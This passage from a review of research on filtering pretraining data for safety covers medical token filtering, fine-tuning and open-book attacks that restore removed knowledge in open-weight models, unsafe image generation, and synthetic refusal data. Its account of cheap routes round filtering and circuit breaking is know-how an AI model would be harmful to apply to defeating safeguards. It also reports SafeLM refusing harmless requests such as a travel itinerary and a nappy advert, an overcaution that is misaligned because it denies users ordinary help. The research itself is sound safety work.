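$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The 7,000-fold figure is approximate. The largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so the figure seems to require extrapolating the trend for unfiltered models to sizes smaller than any tested.

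Loss on medical text is also only a proxy for medical ability, so the team tested the largest models on exams and everyday health questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering cut the correctness of written answers by a factor of ten or more. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model that saw medical tokens in training but was not trained to predict them gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model correctly identified botulism as food poisoning but gave the wrong cause.

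Such a model meets a requirement not to provide medical knowledge, but it still answers medical questions fluently and incorrectly. A user who trusted its answer about botulism could be harmed.

Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford also trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed from 3 to 50 per cent of tokens. When token and document filtering impaired medical prediction equally, token filtering impaired biology less.

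An independent comparison gives weaker support for that advantage. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on the same kind of text. At the largest size, both filters removed 20 per cent of all tokens. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss compared with no filtering. For exams, this is the loss on the text of the correct answers.

| Increase in loss at 1.03 billion parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering |
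|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| Biology exams | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| General web text | −0.02 | 0.06 |

Token filtering did about 2.4 times as much damage to medicine as document filtering did, and 2.3 times as much to biology. At this setting it was stronger than document filtering but hardly more selective. Glarou and Jaggi compared only one setting of each filter, whereas Rathi and Radford compared many thresholds, so this result does not refute theirs. A developer who needs to preserve a neighbouring subject should still measure the damage instead of assuming that finer filtering will prevent it.

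When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's token labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, while further errors mattered less and less. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious. This can remove nearly all the unwanted text, but most of the harmless text goes with it. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left, though it loses some performance on every subject.

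Applying the filter only after 40 per cent of training made it about ten times less effective than applying it throughout. A developer who finds a dangerous subject in the corpus partway through a run therefore can't fully correct the mistake by filtering the rest of the data.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer may want a model to decline questions about a subject removed from its training data instead of making up answers. This could be difficult, because in earlier experiments on toxicity, models trained on less abusive text were worse at recognising abuse. Rathi and Radford tested whether removing knowledge has a similar effect. They fine-tuned conversational 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions while answering other requests normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

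The model trained with placeholders for medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused other requests no more often. A model that saw the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

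Rathi and Radford think that token filtering makes the task easier because the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder, since an insult can consist entirely of words the model has often seen in harmless sentences. A further test fits this explanation. Small classifiers reading the filtered models' activations could separate unfamiliar medical text from non-medical text almost as well as with an unfiltered model, but they were worse at separating two unfamiliar subjects, neurology and infectious disease.

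The same idea may explain the trouble with document filtering. Many medical words survive in documents that are mostly about other subjects, so the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar no longer matches the boundary between medicine and everything else. When the team trained the models to refuse with a single token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model made fewer mistakes on ordinary requests. On health questions it refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model, while the model trained with placeholders again refused much more often.

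Token filtering could make it easier to train a model to decline a whole subject, but it would not help the model refuse dangerous virology questions while answering safe ones. The refusals would still come from post-training, so curation alone would not achieve them. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesises that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities such as a willingness to help with harmful requests.

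### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who has an open-weight model's parameters can train it on the missing subject. *Deep Ignorance* simulated this by fine-tuning its models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the labelled biology papers. That is more than earlier published attacks of this kind used, but only about 0.06 per cent of the models' original training.

The filtered models learned some of the biology but still knew noticeably less of it than the unfiltered model. For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted text, and before any tampering it suppressed the biology about as well as filtering did. But a small amount of fine-tuning undid it, and so did training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles. The filtered models learned none of the missing biology from those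 same articles. A business that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

The team also tried to replace the filtered-out knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with wrong facts, once subtly and once drastically, and added the results to midtraining. They hoped the model would believe the false version and so resist learning the true one. On the multiple-choice test, these models learned slightly more slowly during fine-tuning. On the other tests, the false papers gave no benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

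False papers cannot teach true facts directly, but they may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. The team also suspects that rewriting each paper separately produced inconsistent falsehoods, so the models had no single wrong account to learn. A more carefully designed set of documents might work better.

Other experiments suggest that filtering gives much less protection. Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of medical papers a model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.03 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the token-filtered model 230,000. The *Deep Ignorance* models were still resistant after training on more than a thousand times as much text.

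The different measures probably explain much of this gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs specific facts to answer exam questions. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also larger and pretrained for much longer. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore has to be stated for a particular test, and a developer who cares about facts should not rely on loss alone.

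Both studies of medical filtering also tested unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. They used RMU, a method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical prediction took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after replacing medical tokens. Glarou and Jaggi found that a model with both document filtering and RMU resisted relearning for longer than one with document filtering alone, but they didn't compare filtering with RMU directly.

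Glarou and Jaggi's own method goes beyond curation. They removed medical documents from ordinary training and, at regular intervals, updated the model to make some of those documents less probable. At the largest size, this raised the number of tokens needed from about 100,000 to 2.09 million, with little damage to general text. Training against the subject can evidently add a good deal of resistance beyond what filtering provides.

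A theoretical paper explains why even a perfect filter gives no guarantee here. Let $D_H$ be the harmful data and $\Theta$ the parameters after pretraining. If the filter removes all of $D_H$, then the mutual information between them, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is zero:

$$I(D_H; \Theta) = 0$$

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that this does not show how quickly the model could learn $D_H$ later. Harmless data can give a network features that happen to suit the harmful task. The speed of learning also depends on how the parameters are arranged. The paper describes rescaling some of them so that the model gives exactly the same outputs but learns more slowly. Therefore, neither ignorance nor slow relearning guarantees the other.

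### Scale and the price of an attack

The largest commercial models are far bigger than any in these experiments, so it matters how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same in protein-sequence models. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. As model size increased, the correlation score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071 in the filtered ones. Both improved equally on other proteins.

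Maiwald and colleagues cite *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) for the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether the trend continues in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. It adds that developers' published descriptions of their models often omit how much data they filtered, so outsiders can learn little from commercial practice.

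Fine-tuning the protein models on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but even the 3-billion-parameter model needed less than $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 per run if the attacker already had suitable data. They describe this as reversing the safeguard, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that the models still performed worse than the unfiltered one at the end of the run.

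*Deep Ignorance* concedes that computing power is no obstacle, since someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. But it argues that good data is expensive. WMDP's makers spent over 200,000 dollars on their datasets and tests, so an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something comparable. Truly dangerous material might be harder still to collect. The paper's summary therefore claims resistance to tampering rather than robustness, and expresses hope that this is enough against people who have little data.

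This reply has some merit, because choosing the right documents from hundreds of millions takes knowledge that many attackers lack. But the WMDP figure overstates the cost of the training data alone, since it also covers writing test questions and material on other subjects. More basically, a filter can remove only what was in the corpus, and most of a web corpus was already public. The protein sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used were mostly public too. Truly secret information would be expensive for an attacker to obtain, but pretraining data would contain little of it even without a filter.

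The argument for data curation is therefore strongest for knowledge that is public but scattered, where an expert has to recognise the relevant pieces and put them together. *Deep Ignorance* says that nobody yet understands how the effort needed to build such a dataset relates to the damage it could do.

### Information supplied in the prompt

An attacker can also skip the training and put the missing information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of the labelled papers. Each model was tested closed-book, seeing only the question, and open-book, also seeing the abstract that contained the answer.

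The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to answer from memory, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given the relevant text. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use a scientific abstract, which the models had learned from the rest of their training. No filter could remove that ability without making the model useless for many other purposes. This can be an advantage on a developer's own service, because the developer could supply the missing documents only to trusted users.

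Circuit breaking did prevent much of this. A model with that safeguard often failed to answer even when given the abstract, because the method disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, and models with both resisted the widest range of attacks. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with an open book, because fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking and the abstract then supplied what the filter had removed.

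How much this matters depends on what the model adds. The team notes that someone who can find a dangerous document with a search tool could simply read it, so the model may offer little extra help. That argument is convincing when the task is to look up a fact, but less so when the document is hard to understand, because a capable model could explain it, correct mistakes and combine it with other sources.

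Even then, Rathi and Radford see one remaining benefit, because a model that lacks the background knowledge would have to reason at length about the documents, which would give a monitoring system more text in which to spot the misuse. This helps only while the developer runs the model. Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, has since written that he worries companies are treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to fail as models become more capable.

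## Keeping unsafe images out

Comparing released image generators shows little about the effect of filtering, because each new version changes more than its data. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight generators, on prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures. On average, 20.9 per cent of images were unsafe in version 1.5, which was trained on unfiltered data, and 14.4 per cent in version 2.1, whose developer had filtered out some adult content. But version 2.1 also had a different text encoder. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found that unsafe output instead rose by about 6 percentage points a year across 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026.

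To isolate the effect of the data, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same generator repeatedly on datasets that differed only in size and share of unsafe images. Filtering made the generator safer, but it still produced unsafe images after the team removed every image the filter flagged.

### One generator, seven datasets

The generator had 1.2 billion parameters. Like most current image models, it turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that guide those steps. The team took the encoder from an existing language model and kept it frozen, so only the generator learned from the images.

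The training images came from public collections of pictures made by other generators. The team screened them with LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), a classifier that rates a picture against a written policy with nine categories, including violence, nudity, weapons and animal cruelty. It marked 96,000 of the 7.94 million images, or 1.2 per cent, as unsafe. The team removed the unsafe images from one dataset, repeated them in two others to raise their share, and drew random subsets to make smaller datasets.

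Each finished model produced 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts spread evenly over the nine categories. Many of the adversarial prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people post the prompts they use, so not all of them were engineered attacks. The last three columns show the share of pictures that LlavaGuard rated unsafe.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, with repeats | All prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
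|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

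Among the four large datasets, unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe images and then levelled off. Raising that share from 0 to 1.2 per cent increased unsafe output by 4 points, while raising it from 5 to 9.6 per cent added less than 1. Removing the same proportion of unsafe images can therefore reduce unsafe output more in a fairly clean dataset than in a dirty one.

Friedrich and colleagues describe the increase from 1.2 per cent unsafe training data to 20.6 per cent unsafe output as a 17-fold amplification. This overstates the effect of the data, because nine in ten prompts came from unsafe categories and the model trained on no flagged images still produced 16.6 per cent unsafe output.

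Weapons were the most common type of unsafe image in the original data, at 37.5 per cent of the unsafe images, but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4 added points. Nudity made up a smaller share, 27.9 per cent, but accounted for 1.8 points. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend, perhaps because they depend more on the meaning of a scene than on any particular thing in it.

### Why the share matters and not the number

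Adding unsafe images to a dataset usually raises both their number and their share. Friedrich and colleagues studied the two separately by holding each constant in turn.

When unsafe images made up 1.2 per cent of each dataset, unsafe output was about the same for the million-image dataset (21.5 per cent) as for the full 7.94 million (20.6 per cent), although the smaller one contained about an eighth as many unsafe images. The difference could be chance. When the same 96,000 unsafe images were mixed into 1 million images instead of 7.94 million, unsafe output was 26.2 per cent rather than 20.6. An ideal learner would behave this way, because it reproduces the proportions of its dataset at any size. The 100,000-image dataset fits this pattern less well, with 23.5 per cent unsafe output. The team suspects that so few images lack the variety to train a generator properly.

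Repetition complicates the second comparison. Every model processed 25.6 million images during training, including repeats, so it saw each unsafe image about 3 times in the large dataset and 26 times in the small one. The team therefore trained another model for twice as long as the others, on data with a 0.6 per cent unsafe share. By the end it had seen as many unsafe images as the model trained on the 1.2 per cent data, but its unsafe output rose only from 18.4 per cent at the halfway point to 18.8 per cent. Doubling the unsafe share at the normal training length added 1.6 points. This is reasonable evidence that doubling the exposure matters little, but it comes from a single run and tests only a twofold difference, compared with the eightfold difference in the original comparison.

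A developer can therefore judge a filter by the fraction of unsafe images it leaves behind. This holds at least for datasets of 1 to 8 million images, but commercial datasets are often a hundred times larger.

### Ordinary prompts needed no filter

On safe prompts, between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of generated images were unsafe, regardless of the share of unsafe images in the training data. The lowest and highest rates both came from models trained on data with 9.6 per cent unsafe images. Contamination increased unsafe output only under adversarial prompts, where removing all flagged images from the dataset with 5 per cent unsafe images would lower unsafe output from 28.2 to 18.3 per cent.

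All of these generators, filtered or not, would therefore meet a requirement that at most 2 per cent of responses to ordinary prompts be unsafe, but none came close to that limit on hostile prompts. By contrast, filtering made text models less toxic even after harmless prompts. A likely reason is that a caption specifies most of what a picture should contain, while the opening of a web page leaves much of the rest undecided.

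Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality, but it removed only 1.2 per cent of the images.

### The floor at zero

The 16.6 per cent that remained after the team removed all flagged images could have several causes. The team changed one part of the experiment at a time and retrained the generator, always without flagged images in the training data.

| Change | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| None | 16.6% |
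| Removing images flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Training on real photographs | 23.1% |
| Using CLIP as the text encoder | 14.7% |
| Using SafeCLIP as the text encoder | 9.6% |
| Tripling the generator to 3.6 billion parameters | 16.3% |

LlavaGuard could have missed some unsafe images. The joint filter addressed this by discarding a further 14.7 per cent of the data, but unsafe output fell by only 3 points. At least two of the three other classifiers flagged just 1 per cent of the images that LlavaGuard passed. Judging by the earlier results, that share of unsafe images might add 3 or 4 points to unsafe output, but it cannot explain the remaining 13.6 points.

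Training on 1.5 million real photographs, filtered by LlavaGuard in the same way, led to more unsafe output than training on synthetic images, though the experiment does not show why. This result counts against another possible explanation, that the synthetic images caused the unsafe output because the models that generated them had been trained on the open web.

Changing the text encoder helped most. The fair comparison is between CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and SafeCLIP, a version trained further to unlearn unsafe meanings. They differ by about 5 points, or a third. Both the original encoder and CLIP had learned from data outside the experiment, so "zero" describes only the images the generator itself was trained on. Replacing the encoder also isn't curation of those images.

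The floor comes mostly from prompts that fail only some of the time. When the team generated 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts, 2 per cent of the prompts gave an unsafe picture every time and 40 per cent gave one only sometimes. A user who keeps trying will therefore get an unsafe picture far more often than the average for single pictures implies.

### Unsafe pictures from harmless parts

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the generator builds unsafe pictures from individually harmless parts. A model might learn about knives from pictures of kitchens and about people lying down from pictures of beaches, then combine them in a violent scene.

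They reach this explanation largely by ruling out alternatives, but they have not fully ruled out the text encoder. They compared its output for 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, took the average difference as a direction representing unsafety, and removed that direction while the generator ran, but unsafe output did not fall. This shows that no single direction of that kind carries the unsafe meaning, though the meaning may be spread across many directions. The SafeCLIP result shows that the encoder does matter.

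Other work confirms that image models can combine parts they have never seen together. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small generators on coloured shapes while withholding some combinations. When trained on three-quarters of the combinations, the models drew every withheld pairing of colour and shape correctly. For a fixed number of images, seeing more combinations helped more than seeing more examples of each, so a large and varied corpus may make recombining parts easier. But the models usually failed on unseen pairings of shape and number, and most could go only slightly beyond the sizes and positions in their training data. These were simple geometric pictures, and nobody has traced an unsafe picture in the Friedrich experiment back to its harmless parts.

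Another experiment fits this idea, because its filter removed more of the parts and its floor was much lower. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) chose 11 concepts to restrict in a collection of about 12 million web images, including weapons, copyrighted characters and a few harmless concepts as tests. When prompted for these concepts, a generator trained on all the images drew them 29.06 per cent of the time, compared with 0.11 per cent for one trained only on images without them.

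The filters looked for different things. LlavaGuard classifies a picture by whether it breaks a policy as a whole, and its guidelines can allow nudity in medical or educational images, so a "safe" dataset may still contain many of the elements of an unsafe picture. Sundara Rajan and colleagues removed every image in which their labelling model found a restricted concept. They also tested for particular concepts, which are easier to exclude than an open-ended category such as violence.

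Their filter marked about 38 per cent of the images as restricted, and removing them lowered the model's score on a test of following harmless prompts from 84.21 to 79.30. The team's own method trains on all the images but steers the restricted concepts into a section of the network that the developer then deletes. It recovered part of the loss, scoring 82.31, and drew restricted concepts 1.63 per cent of the time, but it changes the architecture as well as the data.

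Removing a concept completely from the training data is also difficult. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) studied filtering out one of two concepts so that a model cannot combine them, using a harmless combination as a stand-in. The best of more than 20 detection methods found only 94 per cent of the images it was meant to remove, and models trained on the rest could still produce the combination. Even after perfect filtering, fine-tuning could restore this ability. Creţu and colleagues also describe an earlier generator trained without any pictures of people. The filtering was effective, as its developers could not get it to draw a person, but few customers would want such a model.

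### How much of the floor is classifier error

Some of the images counted in the floor may be harmless ones that were misclassified. The four classifiers rated between 9.2 and 19.3 per cent of the cleanest large model's images as unsafe, so the level of the floor depends on which classifier is used. By all four measures, unsafe output rose as the unsafe share of the training data went from zero to 5 per cent, so misclassification is unlikely to explain the trend.

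LlavaGuard seems to mistake flawed pictures for unsafe ones. When the zero-contamination model was a quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard rated 33.5 per cent of its pictures unsafe, twice the final rate. The model is unlikely to have learned unsafe content and then forgotten it, so LlavaGuard was probably reacting to half-formed images. *No Safe Dose* also describes a fine-tuned model whose pictures broke down into artefacts that the classifier flagged as unsafe.

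The other classifiers also have problems. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports that the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, one of the four, agreed with human labels on only 59.0 per cent of 400 generated images. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, because annotators disagree with each other. In *UnsafeBench* by Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), agreement between annotators was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

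LlavaGuard flagged only about 1 per cent of pictures from safe prompts, so it rarely mistakes ordinary scenes for unsafe ones. It could still be much less accurate on adversarial prompts, where a badly drawn fight may look worse than it is. Only careful human labelling of the cleanest model's pictures could show how much of the 16.6 per cent flagged is actually unsafe.

Chance differences between training runs add uncertainty. The team trained five zero-contamination models from different random starting points, and their average unsafe output ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 per cent. The 3-point gain from the joint filter is smaller than that spread, although another pair of runs differed by no more than 0.4 points. The results for SafeCLIP and real photographs lie outside the range.

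Classifiers can also miss harmful images. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pictures that are dangerous because of what they help people do, such as forged records and diagrams of hazardous procedures. LlavaGuard caught 1.6 per cent of these. A dataset filtered with LlavaGuard is therefore, at best, free of certain kinds of visible content, and a generator trained on it may still learn to forge documents.

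### Fine-tuning on safe images

Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive images that all four classifiers had passed. Unsafe output rose in every case. The cleanest model's rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, the largest increase among the models trained on about 8 million images. The rate for the model trained on the original data rose from 20.6 to 26.6 per cent. Removing the unsafe images, which made up 1.2 per cent of the original data, lowered unsafe output by 4 points before fine-tuning but by 1.3 points afterwards.

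The team suspects that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic, so scenes that had been too crude to count as unsafe now counted. If so, the generator had already learned most of what it needed, which would fit the idea that it combines harmless parts. By contrast, training on unrelated text did not restore the biology missing from the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*. Specific facts have to be supplied to a model, but a generator may be able to assemble an unsafe scene from what it has already learned.

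SafeCLIP did not prevent the rise. In a shorter round of fine-tuning, the rate for the cleanest model with that encoder rose from 9.2 to 18.6 per cent, though the model remained safer than the one with the original encoder.

### Restoring a balance that filtering upset

Filtering can also change how a model responds to harmless prompts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes filtering violent and sexual pictures out of hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI preferred to lose good images rather than keep bad ones, and most of the roughly 5 per cent it removed were harmless.

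OpenAI compared two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, trained with and without the filter. The filtered version produced less explicit material. But when asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by only 6 per cent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

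The company corrected this by reweighting the images it had kept. It trained a classifier on images drawn equally from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, to estimate which of the two each image $x$ came from. The weight of an image was the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

An image's weight is the probability that it came from the unfiltered data divided by the probability that it came from the filtered data. An image with an 80 per cent chance of being from the unfiltered data therefore gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Because the draws are split equally between the two datasets, Bayes' rule makes this ratio equal to the frequency of such images in the unfiltered data divided by their frequency in the filtered data.

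OpenAI gives the example of a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of the remaining images. A classifier that can only tell cats from dogs would give each dog a weight of $\frac{1/2}{1/3} = 1.5$ and each cat $\frac{1/2}{2/3} = 0.75$. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the equal balance.

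The method needs a weak classifier. A perfect one would learn the filter's own rule, and every image the filter kept would then get the same weight, because removing the others made all the kept images more common by the same factor. Equal weights would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier based on a small CLIP model, which could identify broad categories but could not predict whether the filter would remove a particular image.

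With the weights applied, one of the two words was 1 per cent less frequent than in the unfiltered data and the other was 1 per cent more frequent. These figures describe the weighted captions, not the generated pictures. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the weights, and reports that the model's responses to the prompts that had shown bias became much more like the unfiltered model's.

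Reweighting could meet this requirement because the requirement concerned a proportion, and the filtered data still contained many pictures of women that a classifier could recognise. The target was also modest, since the weights were meant only to restore the original balance, in which most pictures of a chief executive already showed men.

For its next model, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. This left more images to train on and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

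## Refusing harmful requests

A model that never learned how to make a poison cannot explain it, even if it tries to answer. To refuse, a model must recognise that a request is harmful, often when it knows the answer, and respond in a way that ordinary web pages rarely show. For example, most people who write about picking locks want to explain it, and people who don't want to help burglars rarely publish a refusal.

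Selecting from existing documents does little to teach a model to refuse, because removing harmful answers does not add refusals. Researchers have instead added rewritten pages, synthetic refusals and safety verdicts to the pretraining text, which is curation in the broad sense. These additions made models safer, but the largest gains also depended on post-training.

### Refusals in base models

Some base models refuse harmful requests. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *base llms refuse too*, reports a test of three base models on 100 harmful instructions. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the instructions, while the chat versions of the same models refused 90 per cent.

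Two of the three models were trained after the release of ChatGPT, so their web text may contain its refusals. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, is older and still refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and in some it said it did not understand or could not help. The post's author suspects that people online often write that they can't help because they don't know how. The test counted any answer that opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so it could have included admissions of ignorance.

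Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect how often a base model refuses. According to a comment on the post, an older base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, though many of these refusals were claims of inability.

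The opening of the answer can matter just as much. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports tests of the base model Olmo-3-7B with the first few tokens of each answer chosen in advance. When answers to unsafe prompts began with a blank line followed by "Okay", 0.2 per cent were harmful, compared with 42.4 per cent when they began with "Okay" but no blank line. An opening apology made the model refuse harmless requests too, such as how to stop a Python process. This base model can refuse selectively, but whether it does depends on a formatting detail.

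Pretraining can also teach a model to recognise harm without teaching it to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identifies a direction in chat models' activations that controls whether they refuse. In the corresponding base models, harmful prompts produced activations close to that direction and harmless prompts did not. Yet according to the paper, base models do not refuse by default. Post-training does more than strengthen what the model learned in pretraining. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that it changes the refusal direction, and that a direction taken from the base model works poorly for controlling the post-trained model.

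### Filtering, rewriting and adding refusals

Maini and colleagues used a harmfulness tag, which is a form of labelling, and also measured the effect of each of their other changes to the pretraining text. They scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a series of corpora.

The filtered corpus kept only pages that scored 0. For the next corpus, a language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks of what they described, in styles ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. One page showed a postcard of a lynching in 1920. The model rewrote the page as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why the picture is a painful part of history.

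The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. It varied the speakers' names and occupations so that the model would not tie refusal to one format. Finally, it had a language model turn such dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which it called moral education.

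Every model then went through post-training that included refusals, followed by the same fine-tuning on school mathematics used in the tests of the tag. Each row from the third onwards adds to the corpus in the row above.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
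| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harmfulness tag added, with a search that avoids it at run time | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. This is consistent with how filtering changes the data. A filter removes unsafe requests along with their answers, and most of the requests that remain are answered helpfully. The 5-point rise could be partly due to chance, but later experiments found effects in the same direction.

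Maini and colleagues report that rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points, refusal dialogues by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1, yet they say that moral education brought the largest gain. They tested each addition only on top of the earlier ones, so the table does not show what refusal dialogues would achieve without the rewritten pages.

Before the mathematics fine-tuning, all the models had similarly low attack success rates, whatever their pretraining text. Ordinary post-training was therefore enough to make the models refuse plain harmful requests. The curated text made that refusal last longer when the models were then fine-tuned on mathematics.

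The team came closest to testing curation alone when it measured base models, before any post-training. Each prompt was the opening of a harmful text for the model to continue, rather than a request. The standard base model continued the text 44 per cent of the time, and the safety-pretrained one 11 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the safety-pretrained model still continued about one text in nine without any clever prompting. The improvement also came partly from invented dialogues in which an assistant refuses, a kind of example that post-training normally supplies.

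The additions had almost no effect on general ability. The average over nine standard tests was 42.8 per cent with unfiltered text and 42.9 per cent with the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can score well on safety by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found that safety pretraining made the model slightly more helpful on them. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge a modest increase in over-refusal.

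An outside test found a clearer drawback. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 300 everyday requests to SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. It responded helpfully to 88.7 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for a model of the same size without safety pretraining. SafeLM refused to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, partly on the grounds that this would be culturally inappropriate. It also declined to help advertise a nappy.

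SafeLM scored 13.1 per cent on a test of following precise instructions, and the other model scored 27.4 per cent. SafeLM had trained on six times as much text and did better on general knowledge and in comparisons of answer quality, so it was not simply a weaker model. But the two models had different post-training data, so SafeLM's pretraining text may not be the cause of its refusals.

Errors in the safety scores could be one cause. Maini and colleagues chose classifiers that would miss as little unsafe text as possible, and these also flagged many harmless pages. If a harmless page wrongly scores 4, it becomes a dialogue in which an assistant refuses something innocent. One classifier that the team rejected gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

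### Starting the additions early or late

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports the experiment in which models trained only on safe text until the additions began. One model never received the additions, so it trained only on filtered text. With ordinary sampling, it was the least safe of the base models. This result supports the earlier finding about filtering, but largely the same team produced both, using the same datasets.

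The filtered model also answered only 6.0 per cent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7 per cent for the model that had the additions from the start. Deleting a page removes many facts that rewriting it would have kept.

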